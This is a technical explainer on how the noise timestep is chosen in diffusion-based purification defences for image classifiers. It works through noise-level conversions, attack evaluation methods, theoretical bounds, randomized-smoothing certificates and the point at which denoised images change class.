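# Choosing the diffusion timestep in adversarial purification

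## What the timestep controls in diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is a defence against tampered inputs to an image classifier. Before an image reaches the classifier, the defence adds random noise to it and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noise into realistic images. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. The defender sets the amount of noise with a single number, the timestep t*.

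*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) writes an attacked image as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ is an adversarial perturbation. This is a change, usually hard to see, that makes the classifier give the image a different label but is small enough that a person would not. The perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and a typical budget is 0.5 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Although that is very little to spread over thousands of pixel values, modern classifiers often drop to nearly 0% accuracy under it.

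A threat model specifies the attacker's budget, the kind of change the attacker makes (some attacks shift pixels sideways instead of altering their values), and what the attacker knows. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker can obtain any information about the classifier and the defence, including their weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about their internals. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence, including its purifier.

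The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images and tends to protect only against the kind of attack it trained on. With purification, a defender can put the purifier in front of an existing classifier without retraining anything, and the diffusion model never needs to have seen an attack. But Lee and Kim argue that, because the diffusion model learns only from clean images, there is in general no proper way to validate settings such as the timestep t*.

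### Noising and denoising

A diffusion model has two halves, and the first involves no learning at all. It is a fixed recipe for ruining an image, usually in 1,000 small steps:

x_i = √(1 − β_i) · x_{i−1} + √β_i · z_i

Each step shrinks the image's pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise z_i (random values from a bell curve). The number β_i sets how much noise is added at step i, and the list of these numbers is the noise schedule. By the last step, practically nothing of the image remains.

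The second half is a neural network trained to predict the noise in an image. During training, it receives the noisy image and a randomly chosen timestep. A good prediction also gives the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which is the direction in which to change the pixels to make the image more probable. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes the result as a process that runs in the opposite direction to the noising and passes through the same intermediate distributions. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and runs this process all the way back.

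Purification starts from an existing image and goes only part of the way. *SDEdit* (2021) had already used a similar procedure to edit images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned it into a defence called DiffPure, which has two steps. The first adds the noise:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · z, with α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

Here x is the incoming image, attacked or not, and β(s) is the noise schedule as a continuous function of time. Many small steps of Gaussian noise add up to one large step, so the defence can reach t* with a single random draw. The factor α starts at 1 and falls almost to 0 by the end of the process.

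The second step solves a differential equation backwards in time, from t* to 0:

dx = −½ β(t) · [x + 2 s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

The term s is the network's estimate of the score. Since time runs backwards, the bracketed term undoes the shrinking and pulls the image towards probable pictures, while dw adds fresh noise. Nie and colleagues solve the equation in steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.1 takes about 100 calls to the network, and the running time grows in proportion to t*. They also tried steps ten times smaller, which barely changed the defence's robustness. The classifier then labels the image that comes out at time 0. Because of the fresh noise, two passes over the same input give slightly different images and sometimes different labels.

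Purification first adds noise to the input. If the input is x + δ, where δ is the adversarial perturbation, the noised image contains √α · x and √α · δ. The perturbation and the picture shrink by the same factor, so the attack is as strong relative to the image as before, but the added noise obscures both.

### From timestep to noise level

What matters, then, is the size of the noise compared with the image. Dividing the noised image by √α brings the picture back to its original scale and leaves x + δ + σ · z, where

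σ = √((1 − α) / α)

This σ is the noise level. Carlini and colleagues use the same relation to match a diffusion model to a chosen amount of noise. *NADD* (2026), a recent purification method, also treats t* as the setting that determines σ. Some papers call t* itself the noise level.

DiffPure measures the timestep on a scale from 0 to 1, while other papers count steps out of 1,000, so t* = 0.1 and t* = 100 are the same setting. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) derives the continuous process as the limit of the stepwise one, with β(t) equal to β_i times the number of steps. In the usual linear schedule, β_i rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so β(t) rises from 0.1 to 20. The two versions give nearly the same noise variance, 1 − α. Lee and Kim put it at 0.012 after 30 steps and 0.606 after 300, and the continuous formula gives 0.012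 and 0.604.

For this schedule the integral is easy, and *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) gives the result as

σ(t) = √(exp(9.95 t² + 0.1 t) − 1)

These diffusion models work on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, whereas attack budgets assume pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The first range is twice as wide, so σ must also be halved before it can be compared with a budget.

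| t* (fraction of 1) | t* (step of 1,000) | Weight on the image, √α | Weight on the noise, √(1 − α) | σ, pixels from −1 to 1 | σ, pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 0.62 |

The last column is the one to compare with the attacker's budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, so at t* = 0.1 the typical noise on a pixel is more than five times the largest change the attacker may make to it. σ is roughly 1.7 times t* between t* = 0.075 and 0.15, then rises faster. Increasing t* from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies the noise by 3.6.

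The table covers the three datasets in the DiffPure experiments: CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes), ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes) and CelebA-HQ (faces). Nie and colleagues used a different pretrained diffusion model for each, but according to *SDEdit*, the models from all three families use a β that runs from 0.1 to 20.

Other models have other schedules, and there the table fails. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) found the linear schedule a poor fit for small images and proposed a cosine schedule, which adds noise more gently at the start:

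α(t) = f(t) / f(0), with f(t) = cos²((t + s)/(1 + s) · π/2)

With the usual offset s = 0.008, t* = 0.1 gives σ of about 0.085 for pixels from 0 to 1, half the linear value. A defender using such a model would have to go to about step 200 to reach 0.17. A third family, the "variance exploding" models, doesn't shrink the image and lets σ grow geometrically, from 0.01 to 50 in the CIFAR-10 version. There, t* = 0.1 gives a σ of only about 0.02, which is less than the 8/255 budget. The same t* can therefore mean noise levels that differ by a factor of eight, and a timestep copied from one model to another is meaningless until it is converted to σ. Carlini and colleagues take the safer approach of fixing σ first and then solving for the timestep that produces it.

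### How researchers score the defence

Researchers evaluate a purification defence by its standard accuracy and its robust accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the purifier and classifier together label correctly, so it reflects any damage the purifier does to clean images. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test images that they label correctly.

Attacking a purifier takes a lot of computation, so Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512 test images, and later papers did the same. With 512 images, the sampling error on an accuracy near 50% is about two percentage points. Nie and colleagues also compared subset scores with full test-set scores for several adversarially trained classifiers. Most were close, but some were as much as three points higher on the subset. This is reason enough to be somewhat suspicious of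 small differences between robust accuracies.

The attack is a bigger worry, because high robust accuracy can come from either a strong defence or a weak attack. Most published numbers come from a handful of attacks and gradient methods.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, limits the total change to the attack budget, and repeats. A purifier that draws new noise on every run gives a different gradient each time, so the attacker averages the gradient over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). For PGD+EOT on CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim take 200 steps and average 20 gradient samples at each, or 4,000 per image.

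AutoAttack is a ready-made set of attacks for comparing defences on equal terms. Its standard version contains four attacks and suits defences without randomness, while its random version contains two and uses EOT. Nie and colleagues ran both against DiffPure because the standard version was stronger in a few cases, and they reported the lower robust accuracy.

PGD and most of AutoAttack need the gradient of the entire defence, which is hard to compute for diffusion purifiers. Ordinary backpropagation must keep the intermediate results of every network call in memory, and DiffPure makes about a hundred calls in a row.

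Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids the problem by running the real purifier in the forward pass and substituting a simpler gradient in the backward pass. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient of the identity function, as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

The adjoint method computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation, which runs from the purified image back to the noised one. Nie and colleagues chose it because its memory use doesn't depend on the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it is only as accurate as the numerical solver, and Lee and Kim doubt that the solver is accurate enough to produce strong attacks.

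Lee and Kim's alternative is the surrogate gradient. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in a few large steps, although textbook accounts such as *Generative Models* (2026) use as many steps for denoising as for noising. The attacker backpropagates through this shortened run and uses the resulting gradient to attack the full purifier. Because the gradient comes from a slightly different defence, it too is an approximation. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory, and they recommend the surrogate only when backpropagating through the real process is impossible.

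### Too little noise and too much

If the timestep t* adds too little noise, part of the perturbation survives the denoising and still fools the classifier. If it adds too much, the image loses the details that identify the object, and the diffusion model fills in plausible ones that may belong to another class. Nie and colleagues (2022) support each side of this trade-off with a theorem and describe a "sweet spot" for t* between the two. *TARO* (2026) describes the same trade-off, and Sun and colleagues show it on individual CIFAR-10 images. The classifier labelled one of their images "frog" after DiffPure at step 100, but correctly labelled it "dog" after DiffPure at step 60. On the linear schedule, that change lowers the noise level σ from 0.17 to 0.10, and the purified images can be impossible to tell apart by eye. For another image in the same figure, step 100 was too small and left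 some of the attack in place. Because denoising is random, though, one label at each step is weak evidence about which timestep suits the dog image.

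## Finding the least noise that hides a perturbation

A defender who wants the smallest workable timestep t* has to know how much noise hides a perturbation. A theorem by Nie and colleagues implies that some sufficient amount exists but doesn't give its value. A calculation for a single image puts that amount far above the timesteps that defenders use.

### The convergence theorem

Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of attacked ones. Noising both up to time t turns them into p_t and q_t. Nie and colleagues measure the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

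D(p_t ‖ q_t) = ∫ p_t(x) · log [p_t(x) / q_t(x)] dx

This divergence is the average of log(p_t/q_t) over noised clean images. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The DiffPure paper proves (Theorem 3.1) that the divergence decreases as t grows unless p_t and q_t are already identical.

The proof is short. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how a probability density spreads out as noise comes in. Substituting it for both densities and integrating by parts leaves

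∂D/∂t = −½ β(t) · ∫ p_t(x) · ‖∇log p_t(x) − ∇log q_t(x)‖² dx

The integral is the average squared gap between the two scores. It cannot be negative, and neither can the noise schedule β(t), so the divergence can only fall. (The proof also assumes that both densities are smooth and die away quickly at large pixel values.)

Nie and colleagues infer that for any tolerance there is a minimum t* at which the divergence drops below it. A decreasing divergence could still level off above zero, so the inference also relies on the fact that both distributions become almost the same Gaussian by the end of the process. Together, these facts show that t* exists, but not what its value is. Computing it would require the distribution of attacked images, which depends on the attacker.

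A more serious problem is that a small divergence between distributions does not guarantee that any particular image will be classified correctly. For an extreme example, which a small perturbation budget would rule out, suppose an attacker could turn every cat picture into an existing dog picture and every dog picture into a cat picture. If the two were equally common, the attacked images would have exactly the same distribution as the clean ones. The divergence would be zero before any noise was added, but the classifier would get every label wrong. *NADD* similarly notes that the theorem does not guarantee a purified image of the same class as the original.

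### The same calculation for one image

For a single image x and its attacked version x + δ, the divergence has a simple formula. Noising turns each into a Gaussian cloud. The clouds have the same spread, and their centres differ only by the shrunken perturbation √α · δ. The KL divergence between two such clouds is

D = ‖δ‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation and σ is the noise level at t*, both for pixels from 0 to 1. The figures that follow are arithmetic from this formula and the linear noise schedule, and not measurements.

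A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. An attacker who changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 makes a perturbation of length √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74. DiffPure uses t* = 0.1 for this budget, where σ is about 0.17. The means of the noised clean and perturbed image distributions are then 10.2 standard deviations apart, and the KL divergence is 52 nats. Reducing it to 1 nat would require a σ of 1.23, or a t* of about 0.44.

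| Dataset and budget | DiffPure's t* | Longest perturbation | σ | Separation, in standard deviations | KL divergence, nats | t* for 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.1 | 1.74 | 0.17 | 10.2 | 52 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224), ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.15 | 6.1 | 0.26 | 23 | 275 | 0.65 |

The perturbation stands out clearly even though the noise on a typical pixel is more than five times as large, because the noise points in a random direction and the perturbation doesn't. Over 3,072 values, the noise has a total length of about 9.4, but its length along any one direction, including the direction of the attack, is only about 0.17. The perturbation's whole length of 1.74 lies along the attack direction. ImageNet comes out worst in the table for the same reason. Its per-pixel budget is half as large and its timestep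 is higher, but it has 49 times as many pixel values over which a small change can add up.

Suppose an observer has both the clean and the attacked image, sees a noised copy of one of them, and has to say which it came from. At 52 nats, or 10.2 standard deviations, the observer is wrong about once in six million tries. For the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 at t* = 0.075, the observer is wrong about once in 40 tries, and at 1 nat about once in four. The 1-nat target is arbitrary, and a stricter defender would choose a lower one.

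Real attacks produce somewhat shorter perturbations than the worst case. Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 budget had an average length of about 1.08. At that length, the divergence at t* = 0.1 falls to 20 nats, and the timestep needed to reduce it to 1 nat falls to 0.34, still more than three times the timestep in use.

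These numbers don't contradict Theorem 3.1. The divergence between whole distributions can't exceed the average over individual images, and may be much lower, because mixing many images blurs the differences between them. The numbers also don't show that purification must fail, because the observer in the example has both candidate images, whereas the denoiser has only the noisy one. But they do rule out the simplest account of the defence, in which noise at these timesteps erases the perturbation and the denoiser only removes the noise. The perturbation is still present at t* = 0.1, so the defence must depend partly on the denoiser and the randomness of the process.

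### Starting the denoiser from the wrong place

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to clean images. Purifying an attacked image is harder because the noised input also contains an adversarial perturbation, which the model was not trained to remove.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) make this their main objection to DiffPure in *ADBM*. They argue that DiffPure assumes the noised clean and noised attacked distributions are close enough for one reverse process to serve both. They say this assumption fails at a small t*, and that raising t* until it holds would damage the image. The single-image figures fit the claim about small t* well.

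Their remedy keeps t* where it is and retrains the denoiser. In training they add a perturbation to each clean image before the noise, and teach the model a path that begins at the noised attacked image and ends at the clean one. The perturbation fades along the way. At an intermediate time t its remaining weight is

α(t*) · (1 − α(t)) / [√α(t) · (1 − α(t*))]

which equals √α(t*) at the start of denoising and 0 at the end. Li and colleagues derived this particular weight because it makes δ drop out of the denoising formula. That matters, since a defender never knows δ.

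On CIFAR-10, with both defences at step 100 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the retrained model had a robust accuracy of 47.7%, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. Averaged over ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy was 53.5% for the retrained model and 49.1% for DiffPure, with standard accuracy nearly unchanged. Correcting the mismatch seems to raise robust accuracy by four or five points at a fixed timestep, give or take about two.

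The mismatch may matter even less than that suggests. The training perturbations came from attacking the classifier, so the method is related to adversarial training. When Li and colleagues generated them without the classifier, the average fell to 50.1%, barely above DiffPure. The gain appears to depend on training the denoiser on the specific perturbations that fool classifiers. However, the retrained purifier did about as well with two other classifiers, so the gain isn't limited to the one attacked during training.

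### Why small timesteps work at all

Liu and Wei tested the explanation that purification moves an attacked image back towards the clean one, and found that it moves the image further away. After purification at step 100 on CIFAR-10, the average distance had grown from 1.08 to 3.64. Purification did bring the distributions closer together, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure of how alike two sets of images are. But across different denoisers and timesteps, a smaller Fréchet distance did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy. How closely the distributions match is therefore the wrong criterion for choosing t*, although Theorem 3.1 might suggest using it.

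Most of the extra distance comes from the random noise. To separate the two effects, Liu and Wei fixed every random draw, which made the purifier deterministic, and fed it slightly different versions of the same image. The outputs were much closer together than the inputs. They call the ratio of output distance to input distance the compression rate. A rate of 0.23 means that purification shrinks a small change to 23% of its original size.

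The table below shows their CIFAR-10 measurements for the standard random denoiser alongside the worst-case divergence from the formula above. In the last column, the attacker knows all the random draws in advance.

| Step of 1,000 | σ | KL divergence at 8/255, nats | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, draws known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | about 3,000 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.04 | about 1,000 | 0.42 | 1.0% |
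| 50 | 0.09 | about 200 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 52 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.26 | 22 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

Compression accounts for the last column fairly well. An attack fails if purification shrinks its perturbation below the minimum size needed to change the classifier's label for that image. Liu and Wei measured these minimum sizes for their classifier on purified images and combined them with the compression rate to predict a robust accuracy of 26.0% at step 100. They observed 23.7%. In their data, the benefit becomes noticeable only once the compression rate falls to about 0.3, which happens near step 50 for this model and budget.

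This may be the most practical way to look for a lower limit, since a defender can estimate the compression rate by sampling random perturbations, without running an attack. But the rate is an average over random directions, and the denoiser compresses some directions more than others. It strongly compresses changes that make an image look unnatural and largely preserves those that resemble ordinary variation between images, so an attacker can search for changes that it preserves.

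Adding noise causes little of the compression. Liu and Wei estimate that it shrinks the difference between two images to no less than about 0.90 of its original length, and it shrinks the images as well. Most of the compression happens during denoising, when the score pulls neighbouring images together. A larger t* helps because it gives the denoiser more time to do this.

### How much the randomness contributes

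At step 100, the defence scored 23.7% against an attacker who knew the random draws, 59.3% against PGD+EOT and 71.9% against plain PGD. The noise did little to erase the perturbation, but it makes one much harder to design, because the attacker optimises against one set of draws and the defence uses another at test time. Liu and Wei found a correlation of only 0.08 between the best perturbations for two different sets. Averaging gradients with EOT raised the correlation with the best attack to 0.17.

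Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar view in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They compared a deterministic denoiser with one that adds fresh noise at each step, and revealed the random draws to the attacker in stages. With the deterministic denoiser, only the initial noising is random, and revealing that noise removed almost all the robustness. With the random denoiser, revealing the initial noise left much of the robustness in place, and most of it disappeared only when the attacker also knew the noise used in denoising. Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness is the main source of robustness and that purification can be weak at removing perturbations.

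An older result seems to support the same conclusion but is less reliable. Nie and colleagues replaced their random denoiser with a deterministic one at t* = 0.1, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. When Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with a stronger attack, the two accuracies were much closer, at 45.8% and 41.2%. Much of the original gap probably arose because the attack worked poorly against a random denoiser. The initial noise was random in all these runs, so the smaller gap is compatible with what Liu and colleagues found.

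Whether this kind of robustness should count is disputed. Liu and Wei treat it as gradient masking, meaning that the defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without making the classifier's decision any safer. That seems a little harsh, because a defender who draws fresh noise after the attacker has committed to an image has a real advantage, which only someone who can predict the random number generator can remove. The choice of t* depends on the threat model. If the noise stays secret, a defence at timestep 0.1 benefits substantially from it. If the attacker can learn the seed, the defender can rely only on the compression, and even step 150 stopped barely a third of the attacks.

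### Deriving the timestep from a guarantee

None of this gives a timestep that provably suffices. One established method does, and it works by fixing σ first. Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new one, which returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of level σ is added to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the top label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

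R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, p = 0.977 gives 2. R is the certified radius, measured in Euclidean length.

The proof uses the same ratio as the single-image calculation, ‖δ‖/σ, which is the number of standard deviations by which an attack moves the cloud of noisy images. Cohen and colleagues show that, among classifiers that return the top label with probability p around the clean image, the one that loses the most probability under this move has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of returning the top label drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R. The result is tight because, for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same p would fail. Certifying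 a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about f.

Since f can be any function, even a random one, it can be a diffusion model followed by a classifier. Carlini and colleagues use this combination and set its timestep by fixing σ for the guarantee and converting it to t*. They denoise in one step instead of many because they found that standard classifiers are more accurate on the one-step results. They repeat the process up to 100,000 times for each image and count the labels to get a lower bound on p. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives the same rule for t*.

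The smallest of the three noise levels that Carlini and colleagues tested was σ = 0.25. This becomes 0.5 for pixels from −1 to 1, so α must be 0.8. The linear schedule reaches that value at t* of about 0.145, and the cosine schedule at about 0.29.

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 runs return the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives R = 3.8σ, or 0.95. This exceeds the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which needs a p of only 0.977, but it is only a little over half of the 1.74 that an attacker can reach under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Certifying 1.74 would require a σ of at least 0.46, or t* = 0.24, even if all 100,000 runs agreed. With a more typical p of 0.99, t* would have to be about 0.34.

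DiffPure's own timesteps fall short of both budgets by this standard. With 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is 0.49 at t* = 0.075 and 0.65 at t* = 0.1. A budget larger than the radius doesn't mean that a successful attack exists, because the guarantee covers the worst possible classifier and a real one may be much more robust. But the certificate applies to a majority vote over many noisy copies, whereas DiffPure normally classifies only one. An attack just inside the radius may leave the correct label with a bare majority, so a single run could be wrong almost half the time.

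Changing the type of noise would not help much with ℓ∞ budgets. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise able to certify an ℓ∞ budget for every classifier must grow in proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values, so in large enough images it drowns out the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) adds that Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on image size. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images also tolerate more noise before their content disappears. For instance, averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels cuts independent noise by a factor of four, which helps to the extent that neighbouring pixels carry the same information.

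*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), which proposes a purifier for models that take both images and text, turns the smoothing bound around to get a minimum noise level directly:

σ(t) > 2‖δ‖ / [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the top label under noise, and p₂ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Both probabilities depend on σ. More noise lowers the requirement on p₁ but also makes the classifier less sure of its answer, so for some images no timestep satisfies the inequality. In the CIFAR-10 results of Carlini and colleagues, who took the best of their three noise levels at each radius, both certified and standard accuracy were lower at the larger radius. They certified 63.0% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 88.1%, and 32.1% at a radius of 1.0, with a standard accuracy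 of 77.0%.

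## Finding the most noise an image can take before its label changes

The upper limit on the timestep t* has little to do with the attacker, because with enough noise the purifier can turn even an unattacked picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. In experiments on ImageNet, the class of a typical image changed near step 500 of 1,000, well above the timesteps in use, but some images changed much earlier.

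### How denoising ends in another class

Many clean images could have produced a given noised image, some more probably than others. A reverse process with an accurate score picks one of them at random according to those probabilities, so the result may not be the original.

The simplest case is a dataset with just two points, +1 and −1, which are equally common. Add noise of level σ to one of them and call the result y. By Bayes' rule, the chance that y came from +1 is

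P(+1 | y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2y/σ²))

Suppose σ is 1 and the noise moves +1 to 0.3. The formula gives 65%, so denoising returns to +1 in 65% of runs and ends at −1 in the other 35%. Averaging over all possible noise gives the overall chance of ending at the wrong point.

| σ | Wrong point, random denoiser | Wrong point, if the denoiser always picks the more probable one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 2.3% |
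| 1 | 22.5% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 39.8% | 30.9% |

The random denoiser does worse because it sometimes picks the less probable point. The randomness that makes attacks harder to design therefore also lowers accuracy on clean images. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 comparison by Nie and colleagues at t* = 0.1, where standard accuracy was 89.0% with the random denoiser and 90.8% with the deterministic one.

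*NADD* illustrates the same failure with a distribution that has one peak at 1 and another at −1. One noised sample from the peak at 1 returns there, while another ends up at −1. The paper calls the second outcome purification error, meaning that the purified image gets a different class from the original.

The example shows how the failure happens but not at which timestep. The outcome in the example depends on σ relative to half the distance between the points, and by that measure real images are very far apart. Two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, lie about 14 apart. Half of that is about 40 times the noise level at t* = 0.1, so the denoiser would never confuse them if they were the only two images. But a great many plausible images lie between them, and a small change to the right details can change the class.

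### An upper bound on the damage

Nie and colleagues limit how far purification can carry an image from the clean original. Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that the network's score has a maximum length. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^{2γ(t*)} − 1) · C_δ + γ(t*) · C_s

where x is the clean image and x̂(0) the purified one. The other terms are:

- ε_a is the adversarial perturbation. (Earlier formulas write it as δ, but here δ is the chance that the bound fails.)
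- γ(t*) = ∫₀^{t*} ½β(s) ds is half the total of the noise schedule up to t*.
- C_δ = √(2d + 4√(d · log(1/δ)) + 4 · log(1/δ)), where d is the number of pixel values. It limits the length of the random noise.
- C_s is twice the maximum length of the score.

The factor √(e^{2γ(t*)} − 1) equals σ because e^{−2γ} equals α, so the middle term is the noise level times C_δ. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, C_δ is about 81 at δ = 0.1. The figures below use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles the L2 norm of the largest perturbation under the 8/255 budget from 1.74 to 3.5.

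| t* | σ, pixels from −1 to 1 | Noise term, σ · C_δ | Longest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.075 | 0.26 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 27 | 3.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.52 | 42 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 99 | 3.5 |

The noise term exceeds the perturbation from about step 10. By about t* = 0.32, the noise term is larger than 111, the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, so every image satisfies the bound.

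The theorem gives no value for C_s. An accurate network's score has a length of roughly √d / √(1 − α), or about 170 at t* = 0.1, which makes the last term at least 19 and the whole bound about 50. Liu and Wei measured an average distance of 3.64 after purification at step 100, or 7.3 on this scale, so the bound is about seven times the measured distance.

The reason is in the proof, where Nie and colleagues split the reverse equation into a part without the score and a part with it. The first part undoes the shrinking of the image but leaves in the noise added by both the forward and reverse processes. In practice the score removes most of that noise, but the proof treats the score only as another possible source of error, so the bound doesn't account for the denoising.

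Both terms that depend on t* are zero at t* = 0 and grow as t* increases. The bound is therefore smallest with no purification, when the distance equals the length of the perturbation. This gives a reason to avoid large timesteps, but minimising the bound doesn't find the best one. The bound also limits distance rather than label changes, and Liu and Wei's measurements show that the two don't always change together.

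### A lower bound on the damage

A growing upper bound doesn't prove that the damage itself grows. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, supply a lower bound. They treat noising as sending the image through a noisy channel and purification as recovering the message. The channel's signal-to-noise ratio is α/(1 − α), or 1/σ². For a clean input, their Corollary 1 gives

MMSE(1/σ²) ≤ E‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ MMSE(1/σ²) + δ_DDPM(t)

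MMSE is the minimum mean-square error, the smallest error any recovery method could achieve, and δ_DDPM(t) is the trained network's extra error. MMSE grows with the noise, so some damage is unavoidable however good the network is. For attacked inputs, Theorem 2 subtracts the length of the perturbation from the lower bound, and Theorem 3 adds it to the upper bound.

The paper uses the MMSE formula for a value that can only be +1 or −1. At the three noise levels, this MMSE is 0.07, 0.45 and 0.80, exactly twice the chance of a wrong return in the two-point example. It never exceeds 1, but an attack on CIFAR-10 can have length 3.5. The lower bound for attacked images can therefore fall below zero, where it is useless, so the clean case is the informative one.

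For their own plot, Zollicoffer and colleagues use Gaussian data, whose minimum error is 1 − α. On the linear schedule this is 0.34 at step 200 and 0.92 at step 500, as a share of the data's variance. Neighbouring pixels in a real image carry much of the same information, so a denoiser should do considerably better than that. The paper also shows attacked images denoised from the same two steps. From step 200 the results keep the content of the originals, and from step 500 they are visibly different. (The paper uses this analysis to argue for many short purification passes over one long one.)

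These are pictures, though, not counts of labels. The theorems also don't identify a step at which the class is lost, because the minimum error rises smoothly with the noise.

### When the class changes

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, looked for that step directly. They took 10,000 ImageNet images with no adversarial perturbation, ten from each class, at 256 by 256 resolution. They added noise to each one up to a chosen step out of 1,000, then denoised it with a diffusion model that received no class information.

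Next they gave the original and the result to a classifier, ConvNeXt Base, and compared its internal activations layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In the last layer, which determines the label, similarity dropped sharply around step 500. In the early layers, which respond to local details, similarity changed gradually from the start and was higher than in any other layer after the drop. Three other classifiers, all from the ResNet family, showed the same pattern.

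The images are consistent with these curves. One dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights. Details kept from the original are therefore poor evidence that a purified image has kept its class.

On the linear schedule, step 500 gives a σ of about 1.7 for pixels from 0 to 1. DiffPure's ImageNet setting, t* = 0.15, gives 0.26. The gap of more than six times suggests a lot of spare room, but I'd

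 be wary of relying on it. The reported similarity is the most common value among the 10,000 images, so it describes a typical image and hides any minority that changes class earlier. A defender feels the loss of even a few percent. In the two-point example, half the noise that produces 22.5% wrong returns still produces 3.4%. Sun and colleagues' dog, which the classifier labelled "frog" after purification at step 100, may belong to such a minority on CIFAR-10.

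*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the transition later, at about 0.6 to 0.7 of the full process. It measures the correlation between changes in image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, using 344 starting images and 128 noising-and-denoising runs for each. On the linear schedule, those timesteps would mean a σ of about 3 to 6, two to four times the noise in the estimate above.

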